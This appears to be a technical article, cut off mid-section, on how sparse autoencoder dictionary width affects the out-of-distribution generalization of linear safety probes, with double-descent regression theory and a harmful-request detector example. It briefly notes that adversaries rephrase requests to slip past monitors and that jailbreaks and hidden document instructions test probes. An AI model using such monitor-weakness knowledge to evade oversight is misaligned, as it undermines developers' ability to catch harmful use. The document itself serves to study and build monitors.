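# How sparse autoencoder dictionary size affects the generalization of safety probes

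## Safety probes and sparse autoencoder dictionaries

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for something a developer wants to catch, such as a request for help with a crime. Researchers can train a probe directly on the activations or first pass them through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Dictionaries range from a few hundred directions to tens of millions, so the choice of dictionary can change the number of inputs to the probe by several orders of magnitude. Published experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a larger dictionary makes the probe better on new prompts.

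### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, the activation, and later layers build on that vector to predict the next token. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the vector has 3,584 entries. A linear probe assigns a weight to each entry and adds the results up:

$$s(a) = w \cdot a + b$$

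Here $a$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is an offset. Developers usually find $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression on labelled prompts, which raises the score on harmful examples and lowers it on harmless ones. They then pick a threshold and flag any prompt that scores above it. A dense probe is a linear classifier trained on raw activations, without an SAE.

A safety probe has to produce one score from a prompt's many tokens. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, fit one of their two probes to the activation of only the last token, when the model has processed the whole prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the basic linear probe as an average over all tokens. They also propose designs that take a maximum instead, because a short harmful passage in a long prompt barely changes an average.

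Wu and Wei, who work at the University of Washington and Anthropic, call such probes a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. They train theirs to detect false statements, sycophancy (siding with a user who is wrong), violations of a content policy, and harmful requests, whether plain, wrapped in jailbreak text, or hidden in documents that an AI agent reads. Work by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks informed probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because the model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe is the only extra work. Kramár and colleagues' best probes roughly matched a prompted Gemini classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the price.

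### The dictionary

Single entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They propose superposition as the explanation. The model would represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which works because only a few concepts are present at once. If so, a list with more directions than the activation vector has entries, and only a few in use on each token, might separate the concepts.

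An SAE learns such a list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder. In the notation used here, with $d$ entries in the activation and $p$ in the dictionary,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the $d$ numbers in the activation $a$ into $p$ nonnegative numbers in $z$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns $z$ back into $\hat a$, an approximation of $a$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $z$ is the amount of that direction in $a$. A latent is a dictionary direction together with its activation value. Lieberum and colleagues chose the word to distinguish learned directions from the concepts they may or may not represent.

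Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The left term is the reconstruction error, which shrinks as $\hat a$ becomes more accurate. The right term is the sparsity penalty, which adds $\alpha$ for every nonzero latent. SAE designs differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. Bricken and colleagues penalized the sum of the latents' values instead of the number of nonzero latents. Lieberum and colleagues gave each latent its own learned threshold and set any value below it to zero. "TopK" SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest values and set the rest to zero. SAEs are trained on ordinary text, usually billions of tokens. The training uses no labels, so nobody has to mark prompts as harmful.

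The width of a dictionary, $p$, is the number of latents it contains, and L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. These are separate settings, so an SAE with a million latents and one with sixteen thousand can both have about 50 active at a time.

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and a probe downstream of it cannot use the information it drops. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore be missing, and nothing in the training loss protects the part that matters for safety.

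### Three ways to train a probe on a dictionary

Suppose a researcher runs $n$ labelled prompts through the model and then through the encoder. The result is a table with $n$ rows, one per prompt, and $p$ columns, one per latent. Most cells are zero. A latent is active if it fires on at least one of the prompts. Every other latent has a column of zeros, so the probe can learn nothing about it.

The direct option is to fit a linear classifier on all $p$ columns, with a weight for every latent.

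A k-sparse probe uses only $k$ columns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of 113 classification datasets, choose them by comparing averages. For each latent $j$ they compute

$$\Delta_j = \left| \text{mean of } z_j \text{ over positive prompts} - \text{mean of } z_j \text{ over negative prompts} \right|,$$

keep the $k$ latents with the largest $\Delta_j$, and fit the classifier on those. They mostly use $k = 16$, for a probe a person can inspect, and $k = 128$, for better scores. Their reason for not using the whole table is a guess that a small number of latents carries the concept. Width still matters to a k-sparse probe, because a wider dictionary has more candidates for the same $k$ places, and the labels now do double duty: they pick the columns and then set the weights.

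The remaining option is to run the decoder as well and train the probe on the reconstructed activation $\hat a$. The table then has $d$ columns at any width. A little algebra connects this to the all-latents probe, since

$$w \cdot \hat a = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w) \cdot z + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A probe on reconstructions is equivalent to a probe on all $p$ latents with its weights constrained to the form $W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w$, so only the $d$ entries of $w$ are free to vary. Widening the dictionary doesn't give this probe more freedom to fit the labels. It only changes how much of the original activation the reconstruction preserves. Experiments on reconstructions and on latents can therefore give different results about the effect of width without contradicting each other.

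### Penalties, scores and test sets

With more columns than rows, a linear classifier can usually get every training prompt right, even if someone has assigned the labels at random. The standard remedy is a penalty on the weights. Writing $\ell(w,b)$ for the average logistic loss on the training prompts, the two common versions are

$$\text{ridge: } \min_{w,b}\ \ell(w,b) + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2, \qquad \text{lasso: } \min_{w,b}\ \ell(w,b) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

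Ridge is also known as L2 regularization and lasso as L1. The names ridge and lasso come from squared-error regression, but the penalties work the same way in a classifier. This $\lambda$ applies to the probe and is separate from $\alpha$, which was used earlier to train the SAE.

Ridge and lasso favour different solutions. If ten columns are identical, a weight of 1 on one of them gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.1 on each. The ridge penalty is 1 for the concentrated version and 0.1 for the spread-out one, so ridge spreads the weight. The lasso penalty is 1 for both, so lasso favours neither, but where columns differ in usefulness it tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Researchers generally use lasso with SAE latents and ridge with raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues do this, and so did Anthropic researchers in a 2024 experiment on the Transformer Circuits Thread,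 where they trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. Comparing an SAE probe with a dense probe under this practice therefore also compares the two penalties.

Probes are usually scored by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, there are 10,000 harmful–harmless pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 means the probe scores the harmful prompt higher in 9,500 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. AUC is convenient for comparing probes because it needs no threshold. A deployed monitor does need one, though, and two probes with equal AUC can raise very different numbers of false alarms. Kramár and colleagues instead score their probes on a weighted mix of false alarms and misses, with the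 heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary traffic.

It also matters where the test prompts come from. An in-distribution test uses new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses prompts from a different source or in a different form. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues train probes on text in one language and test them in another, or train on historical figures and test on cartoon characters. Kramár and colleagues use test sets that all differ from the training data in some way, and several contain types of input absent from that data, including very long prompts and known jailbreaks. They found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. The OOD score usually matters more for a safety probe, because people trying to get past a monitor have reason to phrase requests in ways its training set doesn't cover.

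### Dictionary sizes in public releases

Almost no one who trains an SAE probe also trains the SAE, so researchers can mostly compare only the widths that a few laboratories have released. Gemma Scope covers every power of two from 16,384 to 1,048,576, but only at one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to the Gemma 3 models with the same maximum width. The largest dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) are much smaller.

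| Source | Language models | Widths | L0 | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | several per width | yes |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1M | targets from 10 to 150 | yes |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 | yes |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | about 1M, 4M, 34M | under 300 | no |

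The largest dictionaries remain private, and a dictionary's nominal width can overstate how many of its latents work. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired across ten million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their 1M dictionary, 35% in the 4M and 65% in the 34M, so the 34M dictionary had roughly 12 million working latents. Better training reduces the share of dead latents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 with only 7% dead. For everyday use, the model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends a width of 64k or 256k, not the widest option.

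These releases vary other settings along with width, so comparing their dictionaries does not isolate the effect of width. Lieberum and colleagues trained their 16,384-latent SAEs on 4 billion tokens and their million-latent SAEs on 16 billion. For its two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen-Scope uses an L0 of 50 at a width of 32K and an L0 of 100 at a width of 128K.

### A running example

One example is a harmful-request detector for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 1,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. It reads the last token at layer 20, where Gemma Scope has a narrow dictionary of 16,384 latents and a wide one of 1,048,576. The in-distribution test uses fresh prompts from the same collection. The out-of-distribution test puts harmful and harmless requests inside role-play scripts and other formats that don't appear in the training prompts.

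In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested safety probes in a set-up close to real ones. They took 1,800 prompts, half of them harmful, from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and used 1,200 to train linear probes on SAE latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then froze the probes and tested them on altered versions of held-out prompts.

A thousand labels is also few enough for the choice of inputs to matter. Wu and Wei estimate that a probe judging whether statements are true needs about 8,200 labels on a model with half a billion parameters, and 240 on one with 72 billion, to get halfway from guessing to the best error it will ever reach. These estimates are for a probe that uses every layer of Qwen2.5 models, so they are only a rough guide to other cases. Wu and Wei also found that on some public safety datasets a probe is near its ceiling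 after 32 labels. A comparison of dictionaries on a test that easy would show no effect of width even if there were one, so the example assumes a harder test.

The wide dictionary has 64 times as many columns as the narrow one. If both have an L0 of 50, a typical row has about 50 non-zero entries in either table, or one cell in 328 for the narrow dictionary and one in about 21,000 for the wide one. Even a dense probe has 3,584 weights to fit to only 1,000 prompts, so all of these probes could probably classify the training set perfectly, and training accuracy would not help in choosing between them.

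Both dictionaries compute their latents from the same activation, so neither can add information about a prompt, though either may lose some. They represent that information differently, which could matter a good deal to a linear classifier trained on few labels. The wide dictionary might have a latent for requests about making weapons where the narrow one has only a latent for weapons in general. Or it might have split a useful broad latent into dozens of narrow ones (feature splitting), several of which never fire on the 500 harmful prompts. It also has more latents that could match the labels by chance. But regression with more columns than rows can show double descent, in which test error rises to a peak and then falls again as columns are added, so the number of latents alone doesn't determine which dictionary generalizes better when the prompts and labels are the same.

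## What regression theory predicts as features are added

The exact results on this question concern least squares, a close relative of the logistic regression that most probes use. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the squared gap between score and label. Suppose each prompt supplies a row $x$ of $p$ features and its label follows

$$y = x \cdot w^* + \varepsilon.$$

Here $w^*$ is the vector of best possible weights and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $s^2$. In a safety dataset, the noise would include wrong labels and any part of harmfulness that no linear function of the features can capture. The squared length of $w^*$, written $r^2$, measures the strength of the signal.

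In the simplest version, the features are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) proves double descent for this case, but warns that such white-noise features often have little practical use and are mainly a teaching example. SAE latents are not Gaussian, since they are mostly zero. This case is still the best place to start because its error splits into two parts that respond to width in opposite ways.

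### Fewer columns than examples

When $p$ is smaller than $n$, least squares has a single solution, $\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$, where $X$ is the table of training features. Substituting the rule for $y$ gives

$$\hat w - w^* = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \varepsilon,$$

so all of the error comes from the noise. The excess error is the average squared gap between $x \cdot \hat w$ and $x \cdot w^*$ on a new prompt. With independent features of variance 1, it equals the squared length of $\hat w - w^*$. Averaging over the noise gives $s^2$ times the trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, and for Gaussian features that trace averages $p/(n-p-1)$:

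$$\text{excess error} = s^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \qquad (p \le n-2).$$

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) credit this half of the result to Breiman and Freedman (1983) and extend it to larger $p$ in *Two models of double descent for weak features*.

The error rises sharply near $p = n$ because the training prompts barely differ along some directions in feature space. The trace equals the sum of $1/\gamma_i^2$, where the singular values $\gamma_i$ of $X$ measure how much the prompts vary along each direction. For $n = 1{,}000$, random-matrix theory gives a smallest $\gamma_i^2$ of about 470 at $p = 100$ and about 2.6 at $p = 900$. The direction with the least variation therefore adds nearly 180 times as much noise variance at $p = 900$ as at $p = 100$.

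### More columns than examples

Past $p = n$, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training labels exactly. The standard choice is the one with the smallest squared length, the minimum-norm interpolator:

$$\hat w = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y.$$

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent started from zero converges to the minimum-norm least-squares solution, as does ridge regression when the penalty shrinks to zero. A probe trained without a penalty therefore tends to end up at this solution.

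Belkin and colleagues' derivation for this side takes only a few lines. Substituting for $y$ again,

$$w^* - \hat w = (I - \Pi)\,w^* - X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon,$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto the subspace that the $n$ training rows span. The two pieces are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

$$\text{excess error} = r^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{p}\right) + s^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1} \qquad (p \ge n+2).$$

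The $r^2$ term is the bias. A thousand training prompts span a 1,000-dimensional subspace, and the fitted weights lie inside it, so the fit cannot recover any part of $w^*$ outside it. If no direction is favored, the subspace captures on average a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of $w^*$, so the unrecovered part grows as columns are added.

The variance, the $s^2$ term, shrinks as features are added. Hastie and colleagues explain this by the weight being spread over more features. As with ridge on identical columns, spreading a weight of 1 evenly over $p$ columns cuts its squared length to $1/p$. Spreading the error from a wrong label over more columns reduces its effect on predictions for other prompts.

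The table gives the formulas' values for the 1,000 labels in the running example. The last column assumes a signal five times as strong as the noise, $r^2 = 5s^2$.

| Columns $p$ | Noise term | Bias term | Excess error if $r^2 = 5s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 $s^2$ | 0 | 0.11 $s^2$ |
| 500 | 1.0 $s^2$ | 0 | 1.0 $s^2$ |
| 900 | 9.1 $s^2$ | 0 | 9.1 $s^2$ |
| 999 to 1,001 | infinite | about 0 | infinite |
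| 1,100 | 10.1 $s^2$ | 0.09 $r^2$ | 10.6 $s^2$ |
| 2,000 | 1.0 $s^2$ | 0.50 $r^2$ | 3.5 $s^2$ |
| 16,384 | 0.07 $s^2$ | 0.94 $r^2$ | 4.8 $s^2$ |
| 1,048,576 | 0.001 $s^2$ | 0.999 $r^2$ | 5.0 $s^2$ |

This is the simplest form of double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent to about three decades before the neural-network papers that made it famous.

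A probe can still be poor after variance falls for the second time. A "null" probe, which sets every weight to zero, has an excess error of $r^2$, here $5s^2$. Past the peak, the fitted probe's error reaches a low of about $3.5s^2$ near 1,800 columns, then rises toward the null probe's error. By 16,384 columns, the fit has lost almost all of the noise but also most of the signal. Hastie and colleagues show that when the signal is no stronger than the noise, the minimum-norm fit is worse than the null probe at every $p$ above $n$.

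A reader might object that AUC ignores the scale of a score, and part of the bias is mere shrinkage. The direction of the weights suffers too, though. For $p$ well above $n$, the same calculation gives the squared correlation between the probe's score and the true signal as roughly

$$\frac{n}{p}\cdot\frac{r^2}{r^2 + s^2\,p/(p-n-1)}.$$

With $r^2 = 5s^2$, the correlation is 0.91 at 500 columns (below $n$), 0.60 at 2,000, 0.22 at 16,384 and 0.03 at a million. If a test prompt counts as harmful whenever its true signal is positive, the corresponding AUCs are about 0.95, 0.78, 0.60 and 0.51.

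Real probes do much better than that from few labels. Wu and Wei found that some safety probes come close to their ceiling after 32 labels, even though they have far more weights than labels. This would be impossible if activations were white noise, so something in real data must break the symmetry between directions.

The formulas also give a peak only when $s^2 > 0$. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, show this by reconstructing maps of sea surface temperature from a few measured points. They summarize each map with 100 standard patterns, vary the number of sensors up to 200, and try all 16 combinations of four design choices. They describe the peak as a "pathological signal" entering an "amplifier". The signal can be measurement noise, or real temperature variation that the 100 patterns leave out. The amplifier is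 the near-singular system of equations that arises when sensors and patterns are about equal in number. The peak disappears when there is neither measurement noise nor left-out variation, and also when they regularize the fit.

### When new columns carry new signal

The table holds $r^2$ fixed, which assumes that extra columns add nothing new. But latents are nonlinear functions of the activation, so a linear probe on a wider dictionary may be able to express functions that it could not express on the narrow one.

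Belkin and colleagues model this with a fixed pool of $D$ features, of which the probe sees $p$. The signal in the features it doesn't see acts as extra noise. Write $r_{\text{in}}^2$ for the squared length of the weights on the features in use and $r_{\text{out}}^2$ for the rest. Then, counting the unavoidable noise as well, the total error past the peak is

$$r_{\text{in}}^2\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right) + \left(r_{\text{out}}^2 + s^2\right)\left(1+\frac{n}{p-n-1}\right).$$

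Each added feature moves some signal from the second bracket to the first, where it adds less to the error. In one of Belkin and colleagues' examples, $D = 100$, $n = 40$, the total signal is 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. If features enter in random order, the average total error is 1.04 with no features and 1.7 with 20. It rises sharply as the number of features approaches 40, then falls to 0.89 at 80 and 0.67 with all 100. They prove that using every feature gives a lower error than using any smaller number whenever the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds $D/(D-n-1)$, which is about 1.7 here.

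The best number of features, however, depends on the order in which they are added. In a companion example, the squared weights fall off as $1/j^2$ and the most useful features are added first, a rule called "prescient" selection. With those weights, the formula gives a lowest total error of about 0.12, reached with 14 features. Using all 100 still gives 0.67. So adding all the features was best only because the alternative was to choose them at random. An SAE probe falls between these two cases, since a wide dictionary's extra latents are neither a random sample nor a ranked list, and a researcher who ranks them by the labels has to estimate that ranking from the same 1,000 prompts.

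Hastie and colleagues model diminishing returns by letting the share of signal still missing fall as $(1 + p/n)^{-a}$, where a larger $a$ means that the early features capture more of the signal. When the signal is stronger than the noise and $a$ is small enough, the lowest error occurs past the peak, but the error rises again if $p$ keeps growing. For $r^2 = 5s^2$ and $a = 1$, their formula gives the lowest error at between five and six columns per example. The excess error there is about $4.6s^2$, only slightly below the null probe's $5s^2$.

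The model in *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019) is closer in structure to an SAE. Each feature has the form $\sigma(w_a \cdot x)$, which is the dot product of the input $x$ with a random direction $w_a$, passed through a nonlinear function. An SAE encoder does the same thing with learned directions. Mei and Montanari keep the input fixed, increase the number of features, and derive the entire double descent curve without assuming how much signal each new feature adds. Learning the directions could change this result, as Hastie and colleagues caution about their own models, where the features are given.

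### When the signal lies in high-variance directions

In the white-noise model the bias grows because the signal gets lost among $p$ equally important directions. Suppose instead that a few hidden variables drive both the label and most of the features. Hastie and colleagues write this as

$$x_j = w_j \cdot z + u_j, \qquad y = \theta \cdot z + \xi,$$

where $z$ has only $d$ entries, $u_j$ is noise specific to feature $j$, and $\xi$ is noise in the label. Each column is now another noisy measurement of the same few quantities. Adding columns averages the measurement noise away, and the fit approaches a regression on $z$ itself.

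They find that the error of the minimum-norm fit then keeps decreasing past the peak and is lowest in the limit of very large $p$. With $d = 20$ and unit noise in each feature, the variance of the data is $1 + p/20$ along the 20 important directions and 1 along every other direction. The ratio is about 820 at 16,384 features and 52,000 at a million. The minimum-norm fit favours high-variance directions because a small weight there produces a large change in the score, so it finds the signal almost at once.

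Perhaps the most favourable realistic case for a wide dictionary is one where a harmful request raises the activation of hundreds of latents at once, such as those for weapons, secrecy and illegal purchases. A wider dictionary could then supply more latents that respond to the harm. If only one rare latent responds, widening the rest of the dictionary adds columns but no further evidence of harm. Hastie and colleagues show that when the weights are spread evenly over high- and low-variance directions, the error behaves much as it does for white noise.

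Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler turned the idea into a general condition. Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), they sort the variances of the data along its principal directions from largest to smallest, $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$, and define two effective ranks for the directions after the first $k$. In slightly changed notation,

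$$\rho_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{\mu_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2}.$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, both simply count the remaining directions. If a few dominate, both are much smaller than the count. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $\rho_k \ge bn$, with $b$ a constant. As long as $k^*$ is small enough relative to $n$, label noise adds an error of order

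$$s^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

and Bartlett and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds up to constants. With the largest variance scaled to 1, overfitting is benign when three ratios go to zero as $n$ grows:

$$\frac{\rho_0}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \to 0.$$

The total variance must be small relative to $n$, or the signal gets distorted. The important directions must be few enough for their weights to be estimated from the labels. There must also be far more than $n$ unimportant directions, of similar size, so that the noise can spread across them.

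White noise does not satisfy the $\rho_0$ condition, because $\rho_0 = p$ and $p$ exceeds $n$. A mix of a few large variances and many small ones can satisfy it. For example, with 1,000 labels, 20 directions of variance 1 and 16,364 directions of variance 0.001, $\rho_0$ is about 36 and $k^*$ is 20, assuming $b$ is no more than about 16. The three ratios are then 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06. If the dictionary grows to 1,048,576 columns and the small variances stay at 0.001, $n/R_{k^*}$ improves to 0.001, but $\rho_0$ rises to about 1,070, which is more than the number of labels, and the guarantee for the signal no longer holds. Extra columns are harmless here only if their individual variances shrink as their number grows. In the hidden-variable model, these variances shrink automatically relative to those of the important directions, and $\rho_0$ stays near 40 at both widths.

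Dividing every latent by its standard deviation, a common step before fitting a classifier, pushes the data toward the white-noise case. A latent that fires on two prompts then has the same variance as one that fires on half the dataset.

These conditions also rest on assumptions that SAE latents probably violate. Bartlett and colleagues require the data, after rotation to its principal directions and rescaling, to have independent components with thin tails. Some results hold for other distributions, and Hastie and colleagues prove that the limiting error for one class of nonlinear random features matches the Gaussian formula exactly. But *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can differ sharply, even for the well-studied interpolator that minimizes the sum of absolute weights. Latents that are zero on nearly every prompt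 are a poor match for a Gaussian, so the conditions are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for certifying a particular dictionary.

### What a ridge penalty can fix

Almost nobody trains a probe with no penalty at all. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, ask whether the peak survives when a researcher tunes the ridge penalty well. For white-noise features, with the penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ added to the summed squared error, they show that the best setting is $\lambda = p\,s^2/r^2$. The excess error is then

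$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{s^2}{\gamma_i^2 + p\,s^2/r^2}.$$

The peak came from singular values near zero, which made $s^2/\gamma_i^2$ very large. The ridge penalty keeps the denominator away from zero, so no term can exceed $r^2/p$ and the sum can't exceed $r^2$. A well-tuned ridge probe therefore never does worse than the null probe for any $p$, including $p = n$.

The same formula exposes the limit of the method. When $p$ exceeds $n$, exactly $p - n$ of the singular values are zero. Each of those terms equals $r^2/p$, and together they come to $r^2(1 - n/p)$, the bias of the minimum-norm fit. Ridge tames the noise but cannot recover the signal outside the span of the training prompts. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $r^2 = 5s^2$, Hastie and colleagues' large-sample formula gives these values:

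| Columns $p$ | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 $s^2$ | 0.74 $s^2$ |
| 1,000 | infinite | 1.8 $s^2$ |
| 2,000 | 3.5 $s^2$ | 3.1 $s^2$ |
| 16,384 | 4.76 $s^2$ | 4.75 $s^2$ |

The best ridge penalty reduces the error from infinite to modest at 1,000 columns but barely reduces it at 16,384. Even with the best penalty, the error in the table rises as columns are added. Nakkiran and colleagues' best-known theorem, that a larger model is never worse with optimal ridge, doesn't apply here because it assumes each added feature brings a proportional share of new signal, while the added columns in the table bring none. The theorem's features do so because they are random projections of a fixed, larger set of variables. Hastie and colleagues' model falls between these cases, with diminishing returns from new columns, and its optimally tuned ridge error is lowest near $p =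 n$, where the unpenalized fit is worst. The effect of width under good tuning therefore depends on how quickly new columns add signal, which can't be determined for a dictionary of latents from regression theory alone.

Nakkiran and colleagues also trained classifiers on random nonlinear features of clothing images, with 500 training examples. Weakly penalized classifiers showed the peak as features were added, and optimally penalized ones did not. Convolutional networks on a 100-class image dataset behaved in much the same way, although no single penalty was best for every size. The best penalty also depends on size in the white-noise formula, where the best $\lambda$ is proportional to $p$ and so is 64 times larger for a million columns than for 16,384. A researcher can choose $\lambda$ without knowing $s^2$ or $r^2$ by using leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each example with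 a probe trained on all the others. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for independent features and randomly oriented weights, this method performs as well as the optimum in large samples.

In the hidden-variable model, by contrast, the best ridge penalty at large widths is close to zero. The noise in each feature already acts as a ridge penalty, because summing it over many columns adds a nearly constant amount to the diagonal of $XX^\top$.

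### Sparse weights

An SAE dictionary is meant to represent a concept with a few latents, so that most entries of $w^*$ are zero. Ridge regression can't exploit this sparsity. Rotating white-noise data doesn't change its distribution, and the ridge penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, which rotation preserves. The expected error is therefore the same whether a signal of a given length is concentrated in 20 latents or spread over all 16,384.

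Suppose 20 of 16,384 independent columns carry the entire signal, and there are 1,000 labels. Someone who knew which 20 could run ordinary least squares on them and get an excess error of $20s^2/979$, or about $0.02\,s^2$, where $s^2$ is the noise variance. The best ridge fit on all 16,384 columns has an excess error of at least $0.94\,r^2$, where $r^2$ is the signal variance. Even when the labels contain no noise, so that least squares on the right 20 columns is perfect, the ridge fit loses 94% of the signal.

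Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, prove a general version. Their paper is about learning a sequence of tasks, but the theorem covers a single noiseless task with more features than examples. It compares a uniform ridge penalty with one that can vary by feature. When the true weights are sparse, the uniform penalty's error can be larger by an unlimited factor, because penalizing the useful features lightly and the rest heavily brings the error arbitrarily close to zero. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, with 100 noisy training examples per task, the best feature-by-feature penalty clearly beats the best uniform one when the true weights are one on 100 randomly chosen pixels and zero elsewhere, but the uniform penalty is the best choice when all pixels have equal weights.

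The comparison makes the tailored penalty look better than it would in practice, because the penalty depends on knowing where the signal is, and a probe trainer has to learn that from the labels. Lasso tries to do so, with estimation error that grows with the number of candidate latents, and choosing $k$ latents in advance is a cruder way to try. Still, the result shows that a ridge probe on all latents can fail even when the dictionary contains a small set of ideal latents, so its failure would be weak evidence about the dictionary's quality.

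Nakkiran and colleagues show a related weakness using constructed data with one clean feature and one very noisy feature. Ridge with its optimal penalty does slightly worse with two training examples than with one. The noisy feature needs a heavy penalty and the clean one needs almost none, but ridge applies the same penalty to both.

### From squared error to logistic probes

Logistic regression can fit the training set perfectly with fewer columns than least squares, because it only needs each score to fall on the correct side of zero, not to hit a particular value. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019) show in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* that, for Gaussian features with $n$ and $p$ growing together, the training data become linearly separable (some set of weights classifies every example correctly) once $p/n$ passes a threshold. This threshold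 depends on the strength of the signal and is never above one half.

Crossing it changes the solution that training finds. Below the threshold, logistic loss has a unique minimum. Above it there is none, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss further. The weights grow without limit under gradient descent, but their direction settles on the maximum-margin solution:

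$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(x_i \cdot w) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i,$$

with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. This closely resembles the minimum-norm interpolator, which has an equals sign where the margin condition has an inequality. In both cases the extra columns leave many perfect fits, and training picks the shortest.

The main features of the squared-error account also appear in classification. Deng and colleagues derive the classification error on both sides of the point where the data become separable, confirm it in simulations, and find a double descent curve whose second fall begins just after that point. The error then keeps falling as features are added if every feature contributes equally, but it can fall and rise again if each added feature contributes less signal than the last. In their example of this second case, the normalized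 margin changes steadily in one direction while the error falls and then rises, so a standard error bound based on the margin would miss the best number of features.

*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019) derives exact error formulas for more general Gaussian features and finds that the shape of the error curve depends on the covariance of the features and the direction of the true weights. For random nonlinear features of the kind Mei and Montanari studied, it finds that test error is lowest when there are far more features than examples.

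These numbers don't transfer directly to safety probes. The values in the tables are squared errors, and the peak at $p = n$ moves to a smaller $p$ for an unpenalized logistic probe. With 1,000 labels and Gaussian features, the two classes would become linearly separable at or below 500 columns. Both dictionaries in the running example have far more latents than that, but only active latents count toward $p$ in these results.

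## What changes in the probe's inputs as the dictionary widens

Most latents in a wide dictionary never fire on the training prompts, so their columns don't vary from prompt to prompt. A probe on a million latents may therefore have only tens of thousands of usable inputs, whereas the regression formulas treat all $p$ columns as varying. The number of active latents and how much they vary matter more to the probe than the width of the dictionary.

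### Empty columns

If latent $j$ never fires in training, column $j$ of $X$ is all zeros. The minimum-norm weights are $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$, so the weight on latent $j$ is the dot product of that column with another vector, which is zero. Ridge and lasso also set this weight to zero, because a nonzero weight would add to the penalty without changing any training prediction. Deleting the column therefore doesn't change the rest of the probe, and if the latent fires on a test prompt, it has no effect on the probe's output.

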